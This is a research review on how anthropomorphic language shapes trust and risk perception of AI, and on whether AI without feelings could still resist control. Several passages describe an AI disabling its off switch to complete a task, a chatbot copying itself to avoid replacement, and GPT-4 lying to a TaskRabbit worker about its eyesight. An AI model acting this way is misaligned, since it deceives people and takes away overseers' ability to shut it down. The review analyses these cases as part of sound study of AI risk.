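The warnings of catastrophe clearly changed some opinions. Readers rated AI's impact on society 0.40 points lower than before (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change), and their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor of 36.87). Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, but this cannot explain the fall, because confidence rose in all four groups that read neutral texts.

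Among people who had just read about AI seeking power, the Bayes factor for loss of control was 1.47 in favour of no change, which is inconclusive. This seems odd after such a warning, but the change in the questions probably explains it. Agreement fell by 0.14 points in this group and by more than twice as much among people who read neutral texts about language models. Compared with the neutral group, readers of the warnings ended up more worried about control. Hou and colleagues tested the fall against zero, which does not show this difference.

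The warnings had little or no effect on how people divided responsibility between users and developers. A text can therefore alarm readers about AI in general without changing whom they blame for a particular mistake.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether people who read human-like language start to write it. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of someone chatting with an AI, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. People who read the human-like text about language models did not increase their use of such phrases more than those who read the plain version (Bayes factor of 17.964 in favor of no difference).

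For the group that read warnings, Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that human-like phrases became more common, but give the Bayes factor as 2.671. By their own thresholds that is inconclusive, and in the next paragraph they call a Bayes factor of 2.893 weak. The figure may be a misprint for 2,671, which would fit the word "strong", but the neighbouring figures also have three decimal places, so the number may be right and the description wrong. The tables in the appendix leave out the writing task, so they can't be used to check. Even a Bayes factor of 2,671 would not prove that the warnings caused the increase, since participants described a different picture the second time.

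### Trust in imaginary products

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like language affects trust in AI products. They invented 16 products and paired them by kind, such as two personal assistants or two online health services. Each product had a human-like description and a plain one, both under 80 words. For each pair, the 954 participants saw one randomly chosen product described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. They said which product they would trust more as a user, which would give its users better output, or both.

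If wording made no difference, people would be expected to choose the product with the human-like description half the time. They picked it in 51.0% of the 4,985 choices about personal trust and 50.9% of the 4,968 choices about output. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a large overall effect is very unlikely.

Some products seemed to be exceptions. When asked about personal trust, participants chose the human-like description about 56% of the time for recommendation systems and personal assistants. For security and monitoring drones, they chose it only 43% of the time in the first of the two studies, perhaps because people do not want a drone to seem alive. But this preference disappeared in the second study, where Inie and colleagues used a different kind of human-like language for the drones. They compared many products, so a few differences of this size could easily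 be due to chance.

The participants' comments may be more informative than the percentages. Many people distrusted both products and chose the one that would do less damage if it failed, which has nothing to do with whether a description says "decides" or "calculates". One participant, for example, preferred an AI that transports goods to one that transports people.

Other comments show that plain language, though meant to be more accurate, left some participants with a false belief about what they were choosing. Inie and colleagues replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching" in their description of an assistant called Cameron, and one participant said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another liked a legal tool because "this one doesn't use neural networks", when the description had just called them "weighted networks".

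This also complicates the overall result. Human-like words may have made some products more appealing, while the label "AI" made them less appealing. The plain descriptions removed both, so the two effects could have cancelled each other out.

Advocates of plain language have not always taken the finding into account. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Inie and colleagues, apparently this one, to support a link between anthropomorphic perceptions and inappropriate trust. Inie and colleagues discuss that worry at length, but their experiments did not support it. Inie and Bender, a co-author of the study, still wrote in 2026 that anthropomorphic language promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. They may still be right about over-reliance, because the experiments asked people to choose between two imaginary products, which is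 little evidence of whether they would follow a real chatbot's advice.

There is also some evidence for their view in research they mention in the same essay, in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". A technology's name may influence people's judgments more than the verbs used with it, particularly if they have no other idea of what the technology is.

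### Could the effect be larger outside these experiments?

The articles in Hou and colleagues' main comparison were deliberately neutral explanations of how AI works. A phrase like "the model learns from text" is human-like but not frightening. Human-like wording might matter more in a story about danger, where "the model wanted to avoid being shut down" suggests a motive and "the model produced text that would prevent its shutdown" does not. We can't tell from the warnings whether this is so, because Hou and colleagues did not edit the warnings' language or write a plain version for comparison. A much harder test of the idea that only the substance matters would be to give two groups the same report of an AI's blackmail attempt, with motives in one version and without them in the other.

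Human-like language could also change individual opinions without changing the average rating of AI's impact on society. Critics say such language makes some people too afraid of AI and others too trusting, and these effects could cancel out in the average. Comparing how widely answers spread after each version would help to show whether this happened.

Hou and colleagues also did not measure how much of a mind readers attributed to the model. Readers may have seen no more of a mind in a model that "thinks" than in one with "mechanisms", perhaps because they took the verb as a figure of speech. That would mean the wording was too weak to change beliefs. Or they may have seen more of a mind and not found it alarming, which would mean that such beliefs have little effect on how people judge risk. Chen and colleagues' results make the first explanation seem plausible, since even a video explaining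 next-word prediction hardly changed how people rated language models.

The participants were English speakers in the United States with a median age of 37, and 89% had used a chatbot. People who have already formed an opinion of ChatGPT may be harder to influence than children or older people who have never tried it. The two groups who read about language models also differed before reading anything, with average ratings of AI's impact on society 0.36 points apart. Hou and colleagues excluded 25 of 200 people from the human-like group and 38 of 200 from the plain one. Measuring changes within each person reduces the problem of unequal starting points, but does not remove every bias that the uneven exclusions might have introduced.

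The most serious reply is that people read that AI "thinks", "learns" and "decides" in almost every article on the subject. Hou and colleagues accept that small effects might build up over time or matter across a large population. Everyone in their experiment had presumably absorbed years of such language, so a few more pages, whether plain or human-like, might not have changed their beliefs. If so, the experiment would find no difference even though the language had already shaped what everyone believed.

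Small effects from single articles could add up over years of reading, but there being a possibility isn't evidence that they do, and they could also fade between one article and the next. AIMS ratings of AI's mental capacities rose slightly between 2021 and 2023, as chatbots became front-page news, which gives a rough idea of what years of exposure might do. Human-like language may have contributed to that rise, but so may the chatbots themselves. To separate the two, researchers would have to control what people read about AI for months, for instance by giving them a news feed with the wording changed, while letting them use whatever chatbots they like.

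## Do people trust a chatbot more when they think it has a mind?

The answer depends on which mental capacities people see in the chatbot and on what counts as trust. People take ChatGPT's advice more often if they think it is intelligent, and seem to take it less often if they think it has feelings. However, people who consider it conscious are more likely to say that they trust it. In recent experiments, making a chatbot friendlier changed trust only a little, and it is doubtful that this made people see more of a mind in it.

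### Taking ChatGPT's advice

The best evidence comes from *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a preregistered study in which Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Steve Fleming tested 410 US adults in summer 2024. Participants rated ChatGPT's mental capacities and took a quiz in which they could follow its advice. Half did the ratings first and half took the quiz first.

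After rating ChatGPT's consciousness, participants rated it from 1 to 100 on 20 other mental states. Ten were about intelligence, such as memory, reasoning and planning, and ten were about experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The intelligence items cover much of what other researchers call agency, but not whether ChatGPT chooses its own goals.

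The quiz had 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, has the larger or smaller population. Participants answered, saw ChatGPT's choice and could then change their own. The study measured trust by how often they switched to ChatGPT's answer when it disagreed with theirs. ChatGPT disagreed on 39% of the questions, and participants switched in 58% of those cases.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming presented earlier participants' answers as ChatGPT's advice so that they could control its accuracy. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants' own first answers were right 62.7% of the time, so switching gained them almost nothing. People who happened to receive better advice did not take significantly more of it.

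If I is a person's average rating for intelligence and E their average rating for experience, the published model predicts a switching rate, in per cent, of

constant + 0.31 × I − 1.04 × E + 0.01 × I × E.

It would be easy to conclude that experience matters three times as much as intelligence. But the last term changes the picture. The figure of −1.04 applies only to someone who rates ChatGPT's intelligence at zero (assuming that the researchers entered the raw ratings, as the size of the standard errors suggests). For someone who gives the average rating of 59, each extra point of experience goes with a change of

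−1.04 + 0.01 × 59 = −0.45 percentage points.

By the same reasoning, each extra point of intelligence goes with switching about 0.43 percentage points more often, for someone who gives the average rating for experience. The standard deviation was 25 for intelligence ratings and 19 for experience ratings. Someone whose intelligence rating is one standard deviation above average would therefore switch about 11 percentage points more often, and someone whose experience rating is that far above average would switch about 9 points less often. The second figure is very rough because the published 0.01 is rounded, and the drop could be anywhere from 3 to 14 points.

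The evidence for intelligence is also firmer than for experience, where the result only just reached significance (p = .042). The researchers had extended the study after results from the first 200 participants were inconclusive about consciousness. They registered the extension in advance, but looking at the data partway through makes a borderline p-value less trustworthy. A Bayesian analysis, which is less affected by this problem, strongly favoured including experience as well as intelligence.

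Colombatto, Birch and Fleming suggest that people take knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, and feelings as a sign that a system may be volatile or biased. This is plausible for a quiz about populations, where people don't need a sympathetic adviser, but someone asking whether to leave their husband might prefer a chatbot they think can feel.

### What a single score would hide

Suppose one person rates ChatGPT at 80 for intelligence and 5 for experience, and another rates it at 45 and 40. Averaging the two ratings gives both people an anthropomorphism score of 42.5, but the model predicts that the first will switch about 33 percentage points more often (between 26 and 40, allowing for rounding).

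The consciousness ratings show the same problem in real data. They rose with ratings of experience and, less strongly, with ratings of intelligence, and those two ratings have opposite associations with advice-taking. The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching was only −0.10. A Bayesian analysis was inconclusive on whether any correlation existed, but it gave strong evidence against a positive one. A researcher who had asked only about consciousness might have concluded that seeing a mind in ChatGPT is almost unrelated to trusting it.

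A broad score can also overstate how persuasive human-likeness is. Earlier research reviewed in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) found that people who consider an AI assistant intelligent also tend to see it as more like a person. This may help to explain experiments in which people trusted a driverless car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. A voice may make a car seem more intelligent even though it doesn't improve the car's driving.

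### Reliance, closeness and trust in the technology

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were not more likely to take its advice. People who reported more general trust did take its advice more often (a correlation of 0.41). Reported trust therefore partly reflects a willingness to rely on ChatGPT's answers, but it evidently reflects something else too.

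*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trust, which may explain part of the difference. Cognitive trust is confidence in a system's ability and reliability, while affective trust rests on warmth and emotional bonds. A person can have either without trusting AI as a technology, because that also means trusting the companies that build it and the systems they may build next. Trust in the technology probably matters most for views on regulation.

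In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. All of them used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. The table gives their average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more trust.

| Kind of trust | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Affective trust in their chatbot | 4.03 | 5.74 |
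| Cognitive trust in their chatbot | 4.49 | 4.56 |
| Trust in AI generally | 4.48 | 4.89 |

Replika users had much more affective trust in their chatbot than ChatGPT users did (d = 1.20) and attributed much more of a mind to it, but the two groups had almost the same cognitive trust (d = 0.05). The comparison does not show that Replika caused these differences, because people chose which chatbot to use and the Replika users were about eight years older on average.

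Individuals can differ in the same ways. A widower might say goodnight to his Replika every evening but look up his medicines elsewhere. An accountant might paste ChatGPT's formulas into a spreadsheet without reading them, feel nothing for the chatbot, and think the AI industry is reckless. There was a hint of the first pattern in the quiz study, where more frequent users of companion apps rated ChatGPT as more conscious but took less of its advice.

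Yet some people Manoli and colleagues interviewed were deeply attached to their chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience.

### Friends, gods and thieves

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people for metaphors instead of using rating scales. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited roughly 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, except for four months missed because of technical problems. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ...", then answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it in future. This produced 11,790 usable metaphors. The most common compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each) or a search engine (9%). About 2% described a friend, 1% a god and 0.5% a thief.

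To score human-likeness, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in each metaphor:

score = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)].

A metaphor counts as human-like if it scores above zero. "AI is a teacher" does because "he is a teacher" is more probable than "it is a teacher". To score warmth, the researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how much closer it was to words that people associate with warmth than to words that they associate with coldness. They scored competence in the same way.

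Human-likeness rose by 34% over the period and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. The rise in warmth was small in absolute terms, since monthly averages were only around 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and computers and search engines became less common.

It is also unclear whether people were attributing more of a mind to AI. Someone who compares AI to a teacher may only mean that it explains things well. Over roughly the same period, average ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness fell from 25.6 in Colombatto and Fleming's first survey to 21.5 in the quiz study. Differences between the samples may explain the fall, but the ratings give no evidence of a growing belief that chatbots are conscious.

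People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm and competent trusted it more and were more willing to adopt it. These links were about as strong as those for frequent use of AI. Human-like metaphors were also linked to more trust and willingness to adopt AI, but more weakly. People who called AI a thief, which is also a human-like metaphor, trusted it less. Women trusted AI less than men did, and their metaphors portrayed it as more human-like but less warm and less competent.

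Age, gender, race, AI use and the month of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the type of metaphor and its three scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%. That is a respectable gain from one sentence per person, though most of the variation remains unexplained. The trust and adoption answers were about AI in general, so they do not show who would follow a chatbot's advice.

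### Experiments with friendlier chatbots

Real chatbots often talk as if they had feelings. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, quotes chatbots that told users "I'm really happy for you!" and "I feel this in my bones". If such language made people trust a chatbot more, companies would have a commercial reason to keep it.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent test, found no such gain in trust, although it did not test claims like these. In the study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis, varied its response speed and showed empathy, while the least human-like was neutral and factual. Participants then played a trust game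 with real rewards, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI.

People rated the first version as more human-like, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and wrote more to it. But they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both versions (d = 0.002), and further tests suggested that even a small average effect was unlikely. The effect may differ between countries. Human-like design seemed to increase reported trust in Brazil, and one version reduced it in Japan, but these results are tentative because only about 100 people used each version in each country.

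This is good evidence that a friendly manner does not automatically increase trust. It is weaker evidence about whether seeing a mind in a chatbot does, because the friendlier version did not significantly change ratings of the chatbot's consciousness, intelligence or competence. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had also instructed every version not to claim human characteristics such as emotions. And entrusting points to a chatbot in a game differs from believing what it says about Colombia.

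A smaller experiment did measure belief in a chatbot's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot got three right and three wrong, and participants could check anything online. For half the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words.

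The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this risk, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth may have made people more likely to agree with any answer. It had no detectable effect on whether they checked the answers. Checking depended much more on the person, with 82 participants consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The researchers confirmed that participants found the chatbot warmer, but did not ask whether it seemed to have a mind.

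A chatbot's claims about itself can also lower people's trust in it. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people rated simulated chatbots lower on cognitive and affective trust when the chatbots claimed a relationship with the user or claimed to reason. The result for reasoning claims is compatible with the quiz study, because a chatbot that says it reasons may not seem more intelligent. Reminders that the chatbot was only an AI were also associated with lower cognitive trust. Women and older participants reacted negatively to companion-like behaviour, while men and younger participants showed no significant reaction.

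### Which comes first?

The quiz study found correlations, so cause and effect could run in either direction. People may take ChatGPT's advice because they think it is intelligent, or they may decide it is intelligent after its advice has served them well. Familiarity with ChatGPT could also make people more likely to take its advice and to think it is intelligent.

The random order of the tasks allows a weak test of whether taking a chatbot's advice changes people's beliefs about its mind. Participants who took the quiz first gave higher ratings for consciousness (24.2 compared with 18.7), but the Bayesian evidence for a difference was inconclusive. Their ratings for intelligence and experience were only two or three points higher, which could easily be due to chance. The quiz had only forty questions and did not tell participants whether the advice was correct, so months of good answers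 might have a larger effect.

The evidence on familiarity is mixed. In *CompanionSim*, frequent AI users gave higher ratings for both human-likeness and trust, as would be expected if familiarity increased both. In the quiz study, how often people used chatbots was not clearly related to consciousness ratings or advice-taking. Cheng and colleagues adjusted for AI use and still found that human-like and warm metaphors predicted trust, though they caution that their data cannot establish causes.

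People's attitudes before they use a chatbot also seem to affect how human they find it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, some participants talked to Replika for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Those who wanted company more before they started later saw more human qualities in it (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness made no difference. People who already felt positive about AI, or already credited it with agency, also anthropomorphized Replika more. Feeling positive about AI could plausibly raise trust as well, but the study did not measure whether participants relied on Replika's advice.

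People who saw more feelings in ChatGPT took less of its advice. General goodwill cannot easily explain this, since it should make people both see more feelings and take more advice. Some narrower trait might, such as whatever draws people to companion apps. The method of the Corion experiments could settle the question. Researchers would tell some quiz-takers that their adviser has feelings and others that it has none, give both groups the same record of its past accuracy, and count how often they switch answers.

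## Can denying that AI has wants or feelings lead people to underrate its risks?

Denying that AI has wants or feelings can lead people to underrate its risks if they reason that a system without desires could never work against people. A system without feelings might still resist human control because resisting helps it finish a task. However, nobody seems to have shown that people who deny AI minds are complacent in general. AI experts who see AI as a tool without goals of its own worry less about catastrophe, but the closest evidence on laypeople suggests the opposite.

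### The reassuring inference

Someone who is sure that AI wants nothing may find this argument comforting:

1. AI has no desires.
2. Only something with desires would act against people.
3. Therefore, AI will not act against people.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but "desire" can mean two things. If it means a felt longing, the first premise is plausible for today's chatbots, but the second is doubtful because a chess program captures its opponent's queen without longing for anything. If it means only a tendency to choose actions that bring about a certain result, the second premise is more plausible, but the first is doubtful because even a chess program has such a tendency. The argument is convincing only if "desire" changes meaning between the premises.

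Philosophers disagree about which meaning is right. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* considers four accounts of desire and argues that realistic AI systems could have desires without conscious feelings. *Moral zombies* rejects even the word "drive" for a program's goals, because human drives work through feelings. For safety, this is mostly a dispute about words, since both papers allow that a program can pursue a goal without feeling anything.

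"Acting against people" is also ambiguous, since it may mean being hostile or doing something harmful that people would want to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour without malice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a harmless case, in which researchers trained a program to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, the program collected them and ignored the chests.

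*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) uses the term "negative anthropocentricism" for arguments that reserve certain qualities for humans and treat their absence in AI as a reason not to worry. The opposite mistake is to think that AI would become dangerous by becoming conscious. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, attributes this to confusing consciousness with intelligence. People who make either mistake assume that the danger depends on whether AI has an inner life.

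### Why a system without feelings might stay on

The main objection to the second premise is the instrumental argument, which Steve Omohundro developed in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Some things, such as staying in operation and having resources, are useful for almost any goal, so a system that is good at achieving goals may pursue these things even if nobody asked it to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that is told to fetch coffee and cannot do so if it is switched off.

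Suppose that a robot's only objective is to deliver a cup of coffee, and that its program always takes the action with the highest chance of success. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Otherwise it will succeed. It could disable its off switch before setting out, but the delay would bring a 2% chance of finding the café closed. Its chances of delivering the coffee are

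leave the switch alone: 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

so the program disables the switch. No number in this calculation represents fear or a wish to live. The result would be the same if the robot were posting a letter. Resources can matter in the same way, since money for a taxi might get the robot to the café before it closes.

In this example, the argument holds only if the robot can disable the switch and its program takes account of what would happen if someone used it. The benefit of disabling the switch must also outweigh the downside, so the robot would leave the switch alone if the chance of a shutdown were only 1%. It would have no reason to keep running after delivering the coffee.

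Most importantly, the robot's objective includes only coffee. If its designers subtract a penalty c from its score for disabling the switch, it compares 0.98 − c with 0.90 and leaves the switch alone whenever c is above 0.08. Researchers disagree largely about whether designers can build in such restraints reliably when a system is far more capable and its situation far more complicated.

### How far the argument goes

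Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we could predict about a system if we knew nothing about its goals. He represents this ignorance by treating the goals as if they were drawn at random. Suppose a system can bring about any one of nine outcomes if it stays on, and switching it off leads to a tenth. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, the chance that staying on serves its goals best is 9/10. With n outcomes available to a running system, the chance is n/(n + 1), which rises as n grows.

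But companies train their systems to be helpful and to accept correction, rather than choosing goals at random. So the argument is worrying only if training cannot reliably remove the tendency, which Tarsney says is unclear. He also assumes that the system always picks the option with the best expected result for its goals, which real AI systems may not do.

Even a system that fits these assumptions may be hard to predict. Tarsney proves that we cannot always rank a system's options by how much power they give it unless we know its goals. For example, whether money or secret information gives it more power may depend on what it is trying to do. He concludes that the argument contains "an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction, except when a system has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

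Thorstad is more sceptical. He distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to an AI system, that the system would pursue power, and that it would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system's goals might likewise restrain one another.

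He thinks that language models are less likely than simple programs to pursue one instruction at any cost. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The refusal is good evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence of what a model would do with real laboratories and a real deadline, because describing the right action is easier than taking it.

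There are also many steps between a stubborn coffee robot and a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes them. People fail to specify what they want, and the system adopts goals such as self-preservation along the way. It then improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. When people notice and try to correct the problem, the system resists and outwits them. Someone could accept the first two steps and doubt the others.

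None of this supports the inference that a system without desires will never act against people. A single unfeeling robot that disables its off switch is enough to refute it. Thorstad doubts that AI would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe. He may be right, but the reason would have to be something other than AI's lack of feelings, such as good training or limited access.

### The case that people are projecting

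Some critics think that fear of an AI survival drive reveals more about people than about AI. The Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) begins with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television and in *The New York Times*. In his telling, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Harari took this as proof that AI can manipulate people.

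The transcripts show much more human involvement. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They communicated with the worker on its behalf and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. OpenAI's account in its system card, a document describing a model's training and failures, left out these prompts and interventions. Quanta Magazine makes a similar complaint about a story of a chatbot that copied itself to avoid being replaced. Researchers had told that chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs.

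The essay also offers an explanation for such omissions. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and a frightening story makes the product seem powerful, which the essay calls "the best advertising money can't buy". On this view, people who repeat the stories as warnings help sell the technology.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the instrumental argument. She says that a person asked to fetch coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them, and she sees no reason to assume that an intelligent machine would. She adds that nobody worries about a video generator trying to avoid being switched off so that it can finish a video, and that people imagine such a motive in a chatbot because it talks.

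The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further. He belongs to a school of thought that holds that real autonomy begins with a living body that must keep itself alive. A cell has to take in nutrients while keeping its boundary intact, so some things are good for it and others bad. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, because a wrong answer does not damage the system that produced it. Di Paolo thinks an artificial system could care about its survival, but only if its parts depended on one another and on the outside world as a body's do. Survival would then be its most basic concern rather than a means of completing a task. Such a machine would be a poor assistant, since it might refuse risky work such as a trip to Mars.

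If these critics are right, denying that AI has wants could keep people from mistakenly watching for a rebellion and lead them to pay more attention to the people who write the AI's instructions.

### What if people supplied the goal?

Harari's story leaves out the prompts, which is a serious flaw because behaviour that appears only after elaborate instructions is poor evidence of what a system does without them. But the instrumental argument is about the means a system chooses to achieve goals that people gave it, so it doesn't require AI to invent its own final goals. Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it must survive to achieve the goals it was given, even if survival isn't one of them.

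In the captcha story, humans chose the task and the website, but GPT-4 produced the excuse about poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine explains the excuse as improvisation, because text about captchas often mentions visually impaired people. That may well be right, but the worker was still deceived. Mitchell herself says that AI systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

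Her coffee example is a good reply to the claim that all intelligent beings seek unlimited power, but it is less useful to someone who thinks AI has no wants at all. A person who fetches coffee holds back partly because they care about other people and have other things to do. A machine that cared about nothing would lack those reasons, so its restraint would have to come from its training or from limits on what it can do.

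Di Paolo's argument is mainly about whether AI could care about surviving, whereas the coffee robot only has to act in a way that keeps it running. His view could still matter for behaviour. A system that doesn't care about itself might protect itself only in familiar situations and give up easily in new ones, while an animal would keep trying. Researchers could test this prediction without first agreeing on what caring is.

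The claim about advertising is harder to assess. Swoboda and colleagues examine a broader claim, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and distracts from present harms. They accept that investment rose sharply but find no evidence that warnings caused this, and think ChatGPT's popularity is a simpler explanation. They also argue that frightening people would be a risky strategy for a company, because a worried public may demand regulation. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Some companies may still exaggerate, since a company could gain customers from a story about a clever model while opposing the laws that the story leads people to support. A company's reasons for telling such a story do not determine whether the danger is real.

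### Experts who see a tool and experts who see an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that people who deny that AI will have goals tend to worry less about its risks. Its survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, found two clusters of beliefs. Experts who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

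The table shows how many experts agreed with each of five statements before reading anything for the study, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
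| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The groups differed least over whether AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, and far more over whether people could turn it off. An expert can therefore expect AI to develop this drive and remain calm because they think people could shut it down.

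Field reports that believing AI may have welfare of its own had little connection with the other beliefs. This suggests that for experts, as for the readers in the Corion experiments, seeing feelings in AI is largely separate from fearing it. He also describes support for this belief as similar across the groups, but his figures show that safety researchers agreed noticeably more.

Field thinks that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. He writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the instrumental argument. In his detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so presumably knew a little about it. Many more than 21% had therefore heard the term, though few knew it well.

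Among experts who knew the idea well or fairly well, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. The first group contained only about 23 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Experts who knew the idea better were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in opinion).

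The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this term well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Safety researchers may account for part of this gap. The published averages for these researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them, and none can have agreed. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 21%.

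These are correlations, so ignorance of the arguments may not cause the lack of concern. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and some make it their career. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's study. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

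Field also asked each expert to read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions changed little, and he could not show that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

### Do laypeople who deny AI minds worry less?

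Field surveyed experts, who have heard many technical arguments about AI and may have professional reasons for their views. His results cannot show how laypeople reason from "it's only a program". Few laypeople seem to hold that view completely, since Americans surveyed by Anthis and colleagues rated language models only a little below the midpoint for having their own motivations.

Firm denial can be measured with a questionnaire. Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, asked Portuguese participants how far they agreed with statements such as "Even if ultrasophisticated, a robot will never have consciousness". Other statements made the same claim about emotions, morality and human-like language. Agreeing that a robot will "never" have these capacities is a stronger commitment than giving today's chatbots a low rating, because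 it also covers future machines. The scale does not measure the other part of an anti-anthropomorphic attitude, which is objecting when people speak as if AI had a mind.

Denial was common but not extreme. In a sample of 330 people, the average answer on the seven-point scale was 4.99 for consciousness, 4.69 for morality and 4.26 for using language as humans do. In a separate study of 187 people, the more human qualities people denied robots, the more negative their attitudes towards them tended to be. We would expect the opposite if denial usually made people relaxed about machines.

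Still, someone may dislike robots, or be repelled by the idea of one with emotions, and consider them harmless. The studies also concerned social robots, and their samples may not resemble the Portuguese public because participants invited their friends to take part. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) uses the scale in Poland to study attitudes to generative AI, but its subject is whether people accept AI at work.

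Research on religion gives a similar hint. Giger and colleagues found that scores on their scale were related to religiosity, and *God or the machine* (2026) links religiosity to more negative attitudes towards AI in Chile and the United States. A believer might distrust AI partly because they are certain that no machine can have a soul. But religious people differ from others in many ways, so this is only indirect evidence about denial.

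*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* describes a larger project, but its abstract reports nothing about perceived risk. In its experiments, 3,455 people imagined future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, they attributed about as much consciousness to even the most advanced of these systems as to an ant. Many ratings of the more advanced systems were very low, but others were very high.

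There appear to be no studies of the general public that measure both firm denial that chatbots have minds and perceived risk. The closest evidence comes from the Corion experiments, in which one group read that Corion had neither autonomy nor feelings. But accepting this in a story is different from firmly believing it about AI in general.

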